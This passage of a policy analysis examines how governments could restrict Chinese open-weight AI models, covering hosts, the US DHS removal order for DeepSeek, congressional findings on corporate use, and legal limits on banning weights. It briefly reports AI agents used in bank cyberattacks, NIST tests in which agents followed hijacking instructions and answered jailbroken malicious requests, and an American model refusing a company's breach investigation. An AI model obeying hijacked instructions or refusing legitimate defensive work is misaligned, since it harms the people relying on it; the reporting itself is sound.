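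A determined person might also accept slower hardware that a business with customers waiting could not. Kimi K3 uses only 104 billion of its parameters for each token, though the selection changes each time, so the rest can sit in slower memory. *Hosting 3T-Class MoEs (Kimi K3) on Recycled Hardware* proposes running it on second-hand servers with ordinary memory. Such a server would have to read about 58 gigabytes for every token, and memory of that generation delivers at most about 410 gigabytes a second, so it could produce no more than seven tokens a second. Tests on Nvidia's newest chips reached 370 tokens a second for each user. A task of 100,000 tokens would take at least four hours on the old server and under five minutes on the new chips.

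### Inference hosts and companies with servers

For the largest models, then, a government mainly has to reach inference hosts and companies with their own servers. Hosts are easier to find because they advertise which models they offer and have contracts and premises. If a government orders a domestic host to drop a model, all its customers lose access there at once.

The United States may already have the power to bar American companies from hosting Chinese models or passing requests to Chinese APIs. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* points to a Commerce Department programme for foreign technology that threatens national security. The department used it in June 2024 to ban the products of one company, the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky, and in January 2025 to ban a whole category, Chinese and Russian technology for internet-connected cars. With a category ban, the department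 would not have to name each new developer, but it would still have to decide which derivatives count as Chinese.

Some recent licences require large hosts to sign a separate agreement, which gives governments another way to identify them. In Kimi K3's licence, the threshold for companies that sell access to models is $20 million in annual revenue. A government could require domestic hosts to disclose these agreements, but this wouldn't identify smaller hosts, which don't need one.

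In the invented country used earlier, domestic inference hosts carried 20% of all use. Suppose an order to them binds 95% of that use (b = 0.95) and half of their customers find another way to the model (m = 0.5). Residual use falls by 0.2 × 0.95 × 0.5, or 9.5 percentage points. If internet providers were already blocking the developer's app and website, leaving residual use at about 72%, the order would lower it to about 63%. It might fall further, because some people who lost the app would otherwise have moved to a domestic host.

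Most customers who keep access would probably use a foreign host. As with DeepSeek, the government would again have to rely on geoblocking or network blocking. Companies that handle confidential data may be unwilling to send it to an unfamiliar host abroad, so m could be lower for them than for hobbyists.

Companies that run their own copies don't advertise them. A cloud company knows who rents its machines but may not know which model a customer has loaded. Tom's Hardware notes that a company could also run a banned model through a subsidiary abroad, although cloud providers' identity checks and US export controls would make this harder. A government can restrict which models these companies may use, but it relies on them to comply or on someone to report them.

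Governments cannot practically enforce a halt order on small models that people have already downloaded. A 15-gigabyte file looks much like a collection of films, and running the model leaves no trace outside the laptop. Police would have to search people's homes and computers to enforce a ban on private copies, and few governments would do that to prevent private chatbot use.

### How long the hardware limit lasts

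A model that needs a server today may soon have an equal that runs at home. In 2025 Epoch AI compared the best models of any kind with the best open-weight models that could run on a single gaming card, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, which then cost under $2,500. It fitted a trend to each group and measured how far the second was behind the first:

| Measure | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combination of several tests | 6.3 months |
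| MMLU-Pro, questions from many academic subjects | 7.3 months |
| GPQA-Diamond, difficult science questions | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena, users' preferences between two answers | 12.4 months |

The real lag may be longer. Epoch AI warns that developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular tests, and the lag is longest on the only measure that relies on users' judgement. The calculation also assumes fairly short texts. Models that reason at length can need more than twice as much working memory. By Epoch AI's figures, that would reduce the largest model that fits on the card from about 40 billion parameters to about 25 billion.

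Larger cards explain only part of the progress. Nvidia's best gaming card went from 24 to 32 gigabytes of memory in one generation, while small models improved a great deal at the same size. In January 2025 DeepSeek released a 33-billion-parameter model, trained on R1's answers, that scored 62% on GPQA-Diamond. In May it released an 8-billion-parameter model that scored 61%. At 4 bits per parameter, the memory needed for nearly the same score had dropped from 16.5 gigabytes to about 4, which is available on an ordinary laptop.

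Epoch AI's comparison ends in August 2025, but its later data allow a rough check. In February 2026 Alibaba released Qwen 3.5 Flash, a hosted version of a model with 35 billion parameters, small enough to run on the same gaming card. It scored 144.9 on Epoch AI's general index of capability. OpenAI's o3 had scored 147.3 in April 2025, ten months earlier. The margins of error are wide and this is only one model, but there is no sign here that the gap had grown much beyond a year.

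Large open-weight models are closer to the best closed ones. Epoch AI estimates that they have been an average of four months behind since January 2026, compared with three months in an earlier estimate. If small models are still 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, a model that fits on a gaming card would match a new large open-weight model about two to eight months after the larger model's release. The two lags come from different tests and different years, so this range is only a rough guide to how long an order to hosts could keep a given level of capability off private machines.

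Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) concludes that any capability of the best models is likely to be widely available and unrestricted in less than a year. It also describes models that run on a personal computer as accessible to billions of people, but fewer people can run those that need a top gaming card. For people without one, falling prices matter more. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering fell by a factor of five to ten each year. At that rate, a task that costs $10,000 in computing today would cost $100 to $400 in two years. Competition between hosts accounts for part of the decline, so an order that closed many of them might slow it.

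How much a halt order on a large model is weakened when users switch to a different small model depends on the order's purpose. If the government halted the large model because of a fault in it, such as hidden bias or insecure code, users who switch are no longer exposed to that fault. If the government wanted to keep a dangerous ability out of circulation, a small model with that ability defeats the order even though everyone has obeyed it.

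### Attacks from abroad

The South Korean bank breaches of late September and early October 2026 may well have been the work of someone abroad, whom a domestic halt order would not bind. On 6 October, the count was seven institutions and at least 68,000 people (Smalley, 2026, *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*). By 14 October, regulators had counted 16 companies, including four banks, and about 100,000 exposed records (Park, 2026, *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records*). The records included names, contact details and resident registration numbers.

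The American security company CrowdStrike traced at least some of the attacks to someone using a Chinese-made security testing tool. *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026) reports that the tool ran mainly on DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash model. CrowdStrike had moderate confidence that the attacker was probably a Chinese speaker looking for money. *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (The Korea Times, 2026) notes that nobody had confirmed the attacker's identity or the full extent of the breaches. Regulators were still investigating whether one group was behind all 16 cases, so it would be premature to attribute them all to a DeepSeek model.

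The attacker probably reached DeepSeek's model through a reseller, according to CrowdStrike findings quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Hacker Used ARTEX AI and Claude Agents to Target South Korean Banks* (2026). The case therefore doesn't show what someone can do with a downloaded copy.

A reseller can cut off a customer, and its home state can order it to. But an attacker who loses access to an open-weight model this way can switch to another host or run a copy on a rented server. This attacker also had alternatives, having used a model from Zhipu and one from Elon Musk's xAI. Later in October, CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) described a second campaign that used the same tool and DeepSeek against several high-value targets.

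A halt order could put defenders at a disadvantage, because they would obey it and attackers abroad would not. The chairman of South Korea's Financial Services Commission told parliament that the country ultimately had no choice but to use AI to defend against AI attacks. His government was considering loosening the rules that separate banks' internal networks from the internet, so that banks could use AI more for security. Hugging Face had to use a Chinese model to investigate its own break-in in July, after an American model refused. Still, a ban on one developer's models would do little harm to defenders who had a good substitute.

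South Korea has more control over the banks than over the attackers. Regulators inspected 555 financial companies and found security deficiencies at 130 of them, including missing updates and no round-the-clock monitoring. The commission can order these companies to fix the deficiencies, which would help against an attacker using any model, hosted or downloaded.

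## Orders to domestic users and buyers

A government has its strongest legal authority over people and organisations in its own country. It can order them to stop using a foreign model, whether hosted or downloaded, and it doesn't need the developer's help to do so. Several governments began by restricting use in their own offices. Texas, New York and Virginia restricted DeepSeek on state government devices in early 2025, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). South Korea restricted it on government computers that February.

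### The US order to remove DeepSeek

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) went further in Exclusion and Removal Order 2026-01, ordering federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and to remove any they have. The order is dated 24 July 2026, but DHS did not publish it until 20 October, in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) sets out its terms.

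The legal basis is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion and Removal Order Against Acronis AG* traces to a 2017 directive that barred agencies from using Kaspersky's antivirus software. The Act created an interagency council that examines whether a supplier or product endangers national security and can recommend that agencies stop buying it or remove it. According to Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025), DHS can turn a recommendation into an order for civilian agencies, the Defense Department for defence agencies, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence for intelligence agencies.

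The DeepSeek order exempts agencies' national security systems and their systems for compartmented intelligence. The exemption probably reflects that division of powers rather than permission to use DeepSeek on those systems. A law passed in December 2025 already targeted the use of DeepSeek in intelligence agencies' national security systems, according to a TechCrunch report that Bot Mutiny cites.

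Agencies must immediately exclude DeepSeek and its affiliates from purchases, including from lists of approved products and online marketplaces. They must also remove DeepSeek's products from their systems, along with third-party products and services "developed using DeepSeek implementations", or ask for an exception. They must give a "compelling justification" for an exception, such as harm to a critical function. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, approves or refuses each request.

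Agencies had 60 days from the order's issuance to ask for an exception. If the count began on 24 July, the period ended on 22 September, four weeks before publication. Bot Mutiny points out that the notice doesn't explain how to count the 60 days. Agencies may well have received the order in July, but a supplier that first read about it in October could have been too late to help a customer apply. The first public order under the Act, against the Swiss cybersecurity company Acronis, had also been in effect for two months before the government published it in September 2025, according to Morgan Lewis' *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order* (2025).

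DHS's reasons fit DeepSeek's hosted service better than a downloaded copy. In the order, DHS warns that DeepSeek collects personal information from account holders, and that prompts could carry sensitive data to China, where the law gives intelligence services wide access to companies' systems. A copy on an agency's own server sends no data to DeepSeek, but DHS's warning that the models themselves "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities" still applies. Ordinary malware is much easier to find than behaviour that a developer has trained into the weights, because the most common file format for weights stores only numbers, and a scanner can examine the program files that come with them.

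Nobody outside the government can tell how much use the order stopped. The order describes what might happen if government employees used DeepSeek, but public accounts of it name no agency that was doing so. Many agencies may have had nothing to remove, which is consistent with the demand for immediate removal. By contrast, President Trump allowed a six-month phase-out when he ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products in late February 2026, according to National Law Review's *Executive Branch Targets Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The ban on purchases has a purpose even if no agency used DeepSeek, because refusing a product is easier than removing it later.

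### How far the order extends beyond agencies

The phrase "developed using DeepSeek implementations" clearly covers a document search tool with a DeepSeek model inside it. It may also cover the smaller models that DeepSeek made by training Qwen and Llama models on R1's answers, although their weights come from other companies. Read literally, it could cover an accounting program whose engineers used a DeepSeek model to write some of the code. The finished program would contain no model, so an agency couldn't discover DeepSeek's role by inspecting it.

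Federal contract rules extend orders under the Act to contractors. According to PilieroMazza's *FASCSA Enforcement Begins*, contractors may not supply anything that an applicable order prohibits or use it in carrying out the contract, and they must check a federal website for new orders during the contract. In its advice on the Acronis order, National Law Review said that contractors could only speculate about what "use" means, and recommended that they make a reasonable inquiry into what they sell and use.

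The order does not ban private businesses or individuals from using DeepSeek, as The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) notes. A civil servant can still open the chatbot on a personal phone, and any work document they paste in goes to China just as it would have from an office computer.

### Finding the model inside a product

To comply with such an order, an agency has to know which model is inside each product it uses. In practice it would have to:

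1. List every product and online service that includes an AI model, including features that suppliers have added to products it already had.
2. Ask each supplier which model it uses.
3. Find out which other models that model came from, which the supplier may have to ask its own supplier.
4. Remove or replace the affected products, or request an exception.
5. Check again whenever a supplier changes its model, which can happen on an online service without the customer installing anything.

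The third step is the hardest. Anysphere sells Composer 2 under its own name inside Cursor, its coding tool, but built it on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. This became public only after an independent developer identified the Moonshot model. The DHS order names DeepSeek, so it doesn't cover Composer 2, but another supplier could build on DeepSeek's weights and sell the result under its own name. *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (Udinmwen, 2026) calls such third-party products a major tracking challenge.

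Small gaps in suppliers' knowledge add up along a supply chain. Suppose an agency has ten products that contain a banned model, each at the end of a chain of three suppliers, and each supplier has a 90% chance of passing on the right answer. The agency would have about a 73% chance of learning the truth about any one product (0.9³). It would find about seven of the ten on average, and would have only about a 4% chance of finding them all (0.73¹⁰). This assumes that suppliers make mistakes independently. If several products rely on the same uninformed supplier, the agency could miss all of them.

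### What three companies told Congress

The best public evidence about private use comes from the November 2026 report by two House committees, which had asked Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere for documents and briefings. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) and IANS give the details:

| Company | Chinese models in use | Scale | How the use first came to notice |
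|---|---|---|---|
| Airbnb | Customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen | About 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and summaries of about 250,000 support cases and calls a day | Its chief executive's public remarks |
| DoorDash | 25 approved model families | At least $5,000 in computing and operating costs for each family | A founder's post on X |
| Anysphere | A Moonshot model, as the base for Composer 2 | No volume given | An independent developer's discovery |

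Airbnb runs its models on servers in the United States. None of its daily traffic has to cross a border or pass through an app store that distributes a Chinese app, so the measures described in earlier sections would hardly affect that traffic. A binding order to Airbnb could stop all of it, about 330,000 tasks a day if the two daily counts don't overlap. Most of these tasks are summaries that customers may never see.

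How hard it is to replace a model depends on how a company uses it. DoorDash estimated in its evidence that replacing one model inside a larger system could take up to six months, but said it could switch models almost immediately for most of its other uses. To replace a general-purpose assistant, a company may need to do little more than send requests to a new address. A model built into a larger system is harder to replace because engineers may have trained it on company data, tailored their instructions to it and written other software that requires its answers in a particular format. They have to redo this work for the new model and check that the whole system still performs well.

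An order with a 60-day deadline for switching would therefore leave some companies about four months short. The order could allow more time for deeply embedded models and require companies to drop the rest at once. But companies would then have a reason to describe more of their models as deeply embedded, so a regulator would need engineers who can check those claims.

The committees found that much of the wider use of Chinese models is hard to track because it often involves no payment to the developer. CNAS's *China’s AI Is Spreading Fast. Here’s How to Stop the Security Risks* (2026) reported that Chinese models' share of global AI workloads rose from 1% in late 2024 to 30% at the end of 2025. A precise figure is hard to trust because nobody outside a company can count the requests on its private servers. The article also calls the supply chain for AI software "incredibly difficult to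 audit".

### What the three cases cannot show

Both committee chairmen, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, are Republicans who want less Chinese technology in American products. When they opened the investigation in April, they declared that Airbnb's and Anysphere's choice of models threatened critical infrastructure (House Select Committee on China, *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere*, 2026). They later announced their findings in *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (House Select Committee on China, 2026). By July, they recognised in their letter to DoorDash that companies might choose Chinese models for their capability, lower cost and ease of customisation.

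*US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (2026), published by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quoted Chinese industry experts who called the inquiry politically driven. The newspaper has an obvious interest of its own. A political motive doesn't make the companies' figures wrong, and some of those figures weaken the chairmen's case. DoorDash could leave most of its Chinese models almost immediately, which suggests that companies are less dependent on them than the press release implies.

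The choice of companies limits the evidence more, because the committees picked ones they already knew or suspected were using Chinese models. They investigated Airbnb, for example, after its chief executive, Brian Chesky, said publicly that it was "relying a lot" on Qwen, according to the Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models* (2026). The three cases therefore can't show how common such use is, and the committees call them "illustrative, not exhaustive".

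All three are also technology companies with many engineers. A regional hospital that bought a finished product might not know which model was inside it and might depend entirely on the supplier to replace it. The figures come from the companies' own statements. DoorDash had reasons to understate its switching time, to look less dependent on China, and to overstate it, to argue against a ban. Its count of 25 families also leaves out any that cost less than $5,000 and any that engineers used without approval.

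### Inventories and disclosure

Several of the committees' 12 recommendations would help buyers find out which models they are running. One is an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models behind a product and their origins. Another is a standard that all suppliers would use to record a model's provenance. The committees also want to ban Chinese models from the riskiest uses in critical infrastructure. They would ban them from agencies' own systems and from contractors' work for the government too, with few exceptions. Agencies could not apply these bans consistently without some kind of inventory.

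A useful entry for Composer 2 would list Anysphere as the developer, the Moonshot model as the parent, and the exact version of both models. It would also list who runs Composer 2 and where, and include the SHA-256 hash of the weights so that an inspector could confirm that the file matched the entry. The supplier would have to update the entry when it changed the model.

Cisco's *Models Don't Have Passports* (2026) argues that the publisher's country is a poor guide to a model's technical origins. Anysphere, an American company, built Composer 2 on Chinese weights, and DeepSeek has published models built on Meta's Llama. Cisco suggests that rules about inherited weaknesses consider where the weights came from and how developers trained the model, and that buyers combine disclosure with technical checks. Cisco sells security products and would benefit from demand for such checks, but Composer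 2 supports its argument because a ban based only on the publisher's nationality would not have covered it.

Disclosure works only if the supplier knows the answer and gives it honestly. A buyer could check some entries with the descent tests that model hubs might use, but the tests are sometimes wrong, and suppliers may not allow enough access to run them. Contract penalties for false entries may work better, because they give the supplier a reason to question its own suppliers.

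A bill of materials also accompanies a sale. A company that buys Cursor would learn from it about Moonshot's model, but it would not cover the Qwen model that summarises Airbnb's support calls, because Airbnb doesn't sell that model to anyone. To learn about internal use, a government would have to require companies to keep inventories and show them to a regulator. That would demand much more of private business than a labelling rule, and could be hard to justify for a model that only tidies meeting notes.

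An article in War on the Rocks, a national security publication, suggests acting before models reach users. The Commerce Department could require model hubs to document where models came from and scan them for known signs of tampering, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology could certify model weights much as safety laboratories certify electrical goods. These measures would help companies choose new models, but companies would still have to trace the copies they already have.

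### The comparison with Huawei

Economically, the committees' comparison with Huawei and ZTE network equipment is a good one. American carriers, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying the equipment after the 2012 warning because it was cheap and worked, and each year of purchases added to the eventual cost of removing it. Congress first set aside $1.9 billion of the roughly $5 billion needed for replacements, and didn't provide the rest until December 2024. A buyer has little reason to pay more for a safer product if most of the benefit goes to the country as a whole. For this reason, Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert quoted by Smalley, expects companies and utilities to keep putting lower costs ahead of security.

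The comparison is weaker on the physical side. A model is harder to trace than a radio on a tower, but once a company has found it, replacing it is often easier. The work involves no tower climbs or shipping delays, and DoorDash's slowest replacement would take months, while carriers needed years. Small carriers also had to buy new equipment, whereas a company that changes models can usually keep its servers.

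Network equipment also keeps its owner dependent on the manufacturer, which supplies spare parts and software updates and may be able to access it remotely. Alibaba has no such connection to a copy of Qwen on Airbnb's servers. According to IANS, the committees accept that user data is much less likely to go straight to China when a company runs the model on American servers. They still worry about flaws in the models themselves, and cite research in which some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics. They also worry that companies will come to depend on new versions. If Alibaba stopped publishing weights, Airbnb could keep its current models, but they would gradually fall behind newer ones.

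This independence makes an order harder to enforce over time. Kaspersky's antivirus software needs frequent updates to recognise new threats, so a ban on updates soon makes an installed copy much less useful. The committees mention the Chinese drone maker DJI as another late response, since the government moved to restrict new foreign-made drone models only in December 2025. Because drones eventually break, restrictions on new ones slowly reduce the number in use, whereas a ban on new downloads of an AI model would leave existing copies working.

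US restrictions on Huawei also reach further than the DeepSeek order. A 2018 law forbids US agencies to sign contracts with companies that use Huawei or ZTE equipment as an important part of their systems, even if the equipment has nothing to do with the government's work. A company that wants federal business therefore has to remove the equipment from its private operations too. The rules that apply the DeepSeek order to contractors cover what they supply or use for the contract. A law like the Huawei one for Chinese models would affect many companies that no agency has ordered to stop using them.

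### Why organisations comply more readily than individuals

A rough calculation helps to explain who would obey an order to stop using a model. Let

- A be what the user loses by moving to the best permitted alternative;
- S be the cost of switching;
- p be the chance that the government discovers continued use;
- F be the penalty.

A user who thinks only about these costs complies when

**A + S < pF.**

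A hypothetical contractor would lose $100,000 in quality and higher fees by changing models and spend $200,000 on the switch, for a total cost of $300,000. If it kept using its current model, it would risk federal contracts worth $5 million in profit. A 10% chance of discovery makes the expected penalty $500,000, so the contractor switches. For a person with a private copy on a laptop, the chance of discovery might be one in 100,000, so even a $10,000 fine would have an expected cost of ten cents.

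Large organisations have a high p because they have purchase orders, server logs and auditors, and because many employees know which models they use and can report a violation. Under the US False Claims Act, a contractor that knowingly makes a false claim for government money can owe three times the government's loss, and the person who reports it can receive a share. A single decision can also bring a whole organisation into compliance. When Airbnb's management replaces a model, its whole support operation changes, whereas the government would have to persuade or catch individuals one at a time.

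It is even easier to get agencies to comply, because they don't profit from the banned model and their managers already take instructions from the government. Small companies are more like individuals, because they may have nobody responsible for following such orders and many have no federal contracts to lose. The rural carriers that kept buying Huawei equipment are a partial precedent, because until later rules took effect they were ignoring a warning rather than breaking an order.

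Individuals may still comply if they have little reason to prefer the banned model. Someone who chats with DeepSeek for free can move to another free chatbot in a minute, and many would do so just because the law required it. People with a strong reason to prefer the banned model are less likely to move, as Chinese scientists' continued use of ChatGPT suggests.

A government can lower A for companies by improving the alternatives. The House committees report that the best American open-weight model ranked tenth in a recent independent comparison, behind six Chinese models, and they recommend a national effort to develop better ones. In September 2026 a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones advanced in Congress, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). A good domestic model would make a halt order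 easier to obey, and some companies would switch to it even without an order.

If government agencies and their contractors accounted for 5% of a country's use of a model, an order that bound only them would leave the other 95% in place even if they all complied. The same order could fully achieve the narrower aim of keeping official data from a foreign company, provided that employees also kept their work off their own phones.

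## Whether a government may ban published weights

The US government may refuse to buy DeepSeek's products, as any customer may. Forbidding everyone in the country to publish, download or share a model's weights would be harder to justify, because the First Amendment protects freedom of speech and some lawyers count published weights as speech. The Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech, so both sides argue mainly from lower-court rulings about encryption.

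### The encryption cases

In the 1990s, US export rules treated encryption software as military equipment. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it with a paper describing it. The State Department refused permission for both. Bernstein sued, and a federal district court ruled that the paper and the source code (the form of a program that people write and read) were speech. The court therefore held that requiring a licence to publish them was an unconstitutional prior restraint, a rule that stops speech before publication instead of punishing it afterwards.

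A panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court agreed in 1999, on narrower grounds. The judges reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations. They rejected the government's argument that it was regulating only what the code did. They did not rule on object code, the machine-readable form.

Rozenshtein (2024) explains in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that the opinion in Bernstein's case has no legal force. The full court agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the opinion. The government then settled and let Bernstein post his work. Other courts have still cited the opinion's reasoning.

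Code can count as speech under the First Amendment and still be subject to a ban. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit, which covers four states, held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. The court added that judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it. A year later, the Second Circuit accepted that a program for unlocking copy-protected DVDs was partly speech but upheld an order against distributing it, because the order targeted the program's function.

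### Whether weights are speech

Rozenshtein thinks weights generally fall outside this protection. Even a skilled engineer can't read a list of billions of numbers, and people publish weights mainly so that computers can run them. He borrows an analogy from the legal scholar Orin Kerr, that a padlock isn't speech even though handing it to someone may be the best way to teach them how it works.

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, reach the same conclusion about weights, but they think the First Amendment probably does protect the algorithms for training and running a model, because engineers write, read and discuss them. On this view, the government could ban the weights of DeepSeek's R1 but not the paper explaining how DeepSeek trained it.

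Both analyses compare weights to object code, but the comparison has less legal support than it seems to. A Ninth Circuit panel left open whether object code is speech, in an opinion the court later withdrew, yet Mark and Scher write as if it had ruled that object code is not speech. People also learn more from weights than the comparison implies, because researchers can study them with software, for instance to test whether one model descends from another. To the argument that weights resemble scientific data, Rozenshtein replies that their main use is still to run a model. That is a good answer when a company uses Qwen to serve customers, but it is weaker when a laboratory downloads Qwen to study it.

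Rozenshtein allows two exceptions. The first is that people may have a right to use a model, just as the government could not ban the sale of a video game even if its program file is not speech. But he adds that most users reach models through hosted services and don't need the weights. That reply is weaker if the government also blocks the developer's hosted service, although users could still turn to other models. The second exception is for someone who publishes weights to make a point, such as opposition to AI regulation. The government could still win if it had an important reason unrelated to the message and restricted no more speech than necessary.

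DeepSeek, operating from China, has no First Amendment rights, but Hugging Face and American users do. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made the post office hold communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee asked for it in writing, because the law burdened Americans' right to receive it. American users who want to download Chinese models could rely on that case, but only if a court first accepted that weights are speech.

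### Licences and outright bans

Mark and Scher advise lawmakers to assume that courts will give models strong protection. On that assumption, a law requiring a licence before release would be an administrative prior restraint, which courts can accept if it has four safeguards:

- clear standards for granting or refusing a licence;
- a prompt decision;
- a right to challenge the decision in court;
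- a burden on the government to justify a refusal.

A total ban comes closer to the kind of prior restraint that courts almost never allow. In 1971 the Supreme Court let newspapers publish the Pentagon Papers, a secret government history of the Vietnam War. Mark and Scher read that case as allowing a ban only when publication threatens direct, immediate and irreparable damage to the country.

In 1979 a federal judge stopped a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. A government that tried to stop the publication of R1 today would face the same problem from the start, because anyone can already download it.

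The reason for a ban also affects whether it survives in court. Courts apply strict scrutiny to a law that targets a message, which means the law must serve a compelling interest and restrict little speech beyond what that interest requires. A law that doesn't depend on the message faces intermediate scrutiny, an easier test that requires an important interest and a law that reasonably fits it.

Supporters of restrictions often object both to a model's security flaws and to the views it expresses. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* criticizes Chinese models because attackers can easily hijack them and because they deny the Tiananmen Square massacre. It proposes standards that would measure both security flaws and "ideological alignment with a foreign adversary". A ban based on hijacking tests would have a much better chance in court than one based on a model's answers about Tiananmen.

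### What the TikTok ruling adds

The Supreme Court's closest ruling to this question so far is its January 2025 decision upholding the law against TikTok. The justices assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied, and used intermediate scrutiny. The government had defended the law on the grounds that China could use TikTok to collect sensitive data about Americans and to secretly manipulate what they saw. The Court relied on the data collection concern and found that Congress would have passed the law for that reason alone. It also stressed that the ruling was narrow and that a law against any other speaker would need its own analysis.

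A similar law against DeepSeek's app and website would probably survive, because its chatbot also sends users' data to China. That reason doesn't apply to a copy of R1 on an American server. To ban that copy, the government would need evidence of another danger, such as hidden flaws in the model or its use in cyberattacks. The Court's willingness to defer to Congress's predictions about national security would help the government's case.

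The TikTok law also let ByteDance avoid the ban by selling its American business. A sale would not do the same for published weights, because the copies already in circulation would be the same files even if an American company bought DeepSeek.

### Informational materials in sanctions law

A president acting without Congress would probably use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. Congress amended the act in 1988 and 1994 so that the president cannot use it to regulate, directly or indirectly, the import or export of "information or informational materials" in any format. The law's examples include publications, films, photographs and CD-ROMs.

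In 2020 President Trump used the act to try to remove TikTok from American app stores. Federal judges blocked the measures, partly because the exemption covers informational materials, including the videos users shared, and the ban would have regulated them indirectly. The 2024 law avoided the problem because the exemption limits the president's emergency powers, not what Congress can enact.

It is unclear whether the exemption covers published weights. The argument for coverage is that a published model is a file anyone can download, and that the exemption applies regardless of format and has an open-ended list of examples. The argument against is that those examples are mostly things people read, watch or listen to, while weights are used to perform tasks, as software is. The Treasury's sanctions rules on Iran already exclude some software exports from the exemption.

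The Treasury also generally limits the exemption to material that exists in full at the time of the transaction. Published weights meet this condition, but a hosted chatbot's answers may not, because the service generates them on request. So the exemption could protect downloads of the weights but leave the hosted service open to sanctions.

### The January 2025 export rule

In its last week in office, the Biden administration issued a rule on exports of advanced chips that also controlled model weights for the first time, covering closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. As *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out, the rule excluded published weights, which left most open-source AI development outside the controls. The exclusion followed a long-standing principle of US export rules, which generally don't control technology and software that anyone can obtain freely.

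The rule also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, since there is little point in restricting a capability that anyone can download. A strong enough Chinese release could therefore have loosened the controls on American closed models.

The rule never took full effect. In May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. The Commerce Department has since concentrated on computing power. Its November 2026 rule requires a licence for chips in data centres that provide significant computing to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

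### The 2025 Senate bill

Senator Josh Hawley proposed a much broader measure in January 2025, days after DeepSeek released R1. His bill would have banned imports of AI technology developed in China, exports of American AI technology to China, and joint research between the two countries. Violators would have faced the penalties in US export control law, which reach 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for a wilful violation.

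Commentators pointed out that downloading a DeepSeek model could count as an import under the bill, in which case a student who downloaded one would have faced a higher maximum sentence than many violent crimes carry. The bill did not become law, but officials returned to some of its ideas 18 months later.

### The push for restrictions after Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and said it would publish the weights on 27 July. Between those dates, several senior officials accused the company of copying American models through distillation. Uren reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table". According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), officials distinguished acceptable distillation from large-scale, covert copying.

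Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that Moonshot had used Anthropic's Fable 5 to build K3. This accusation offers a reason for acting against Chinese models alone. Moonshot denied distilling K3 from other models. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert thought there had been little time for Fable 5 to contribute, and Dean Ball of OpenAI doubted that distillation could explain K3's performance.

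Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* lists other measures that officials floated besides an emergency declaration, including a ban in government systems, warning letters from intelligence agencies and financial regulators, and disclosure requirements. The main legal routes to a wider ban differ in what they could cover:

| Legal route | What it could cover | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
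| New act of Congress | Publishing, hosting, downloading or use | The First Amendment |
| Emergency powers | Commercial transactions involving Chinese models | The exemption for informational materials, and the First Amendment |
| Commerce Department programme used against Kaspersky | Hosting by American companies | The same two, because the programme rests on the same emergency powers |
| Export controls | What Americans send abroad | They don't govern what Americans download |
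| International Trade Commission order | Imports that infringe intellectual property | A 2015 appeals court ruling limits such orders to physical goods |

*Regulate, Don't Ban* recommends the last route for a company that believes a Chinese developer has stolen its intellectual property. But the 2015 ruling, which concerned digital models of teeth sent over the internet, suggests that the commission could not stop a download.

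### Arguments for and against a ban

The case for a ban begins with security. TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026) cites tests by the US standards agency NIST. In hijacking tests, agents running DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents running American models. In another, a DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests that used a jailbreak, while American models answered 8%. These results apply only to the versions NIST tested. Users can also strip the safeguards from American open-weight models.

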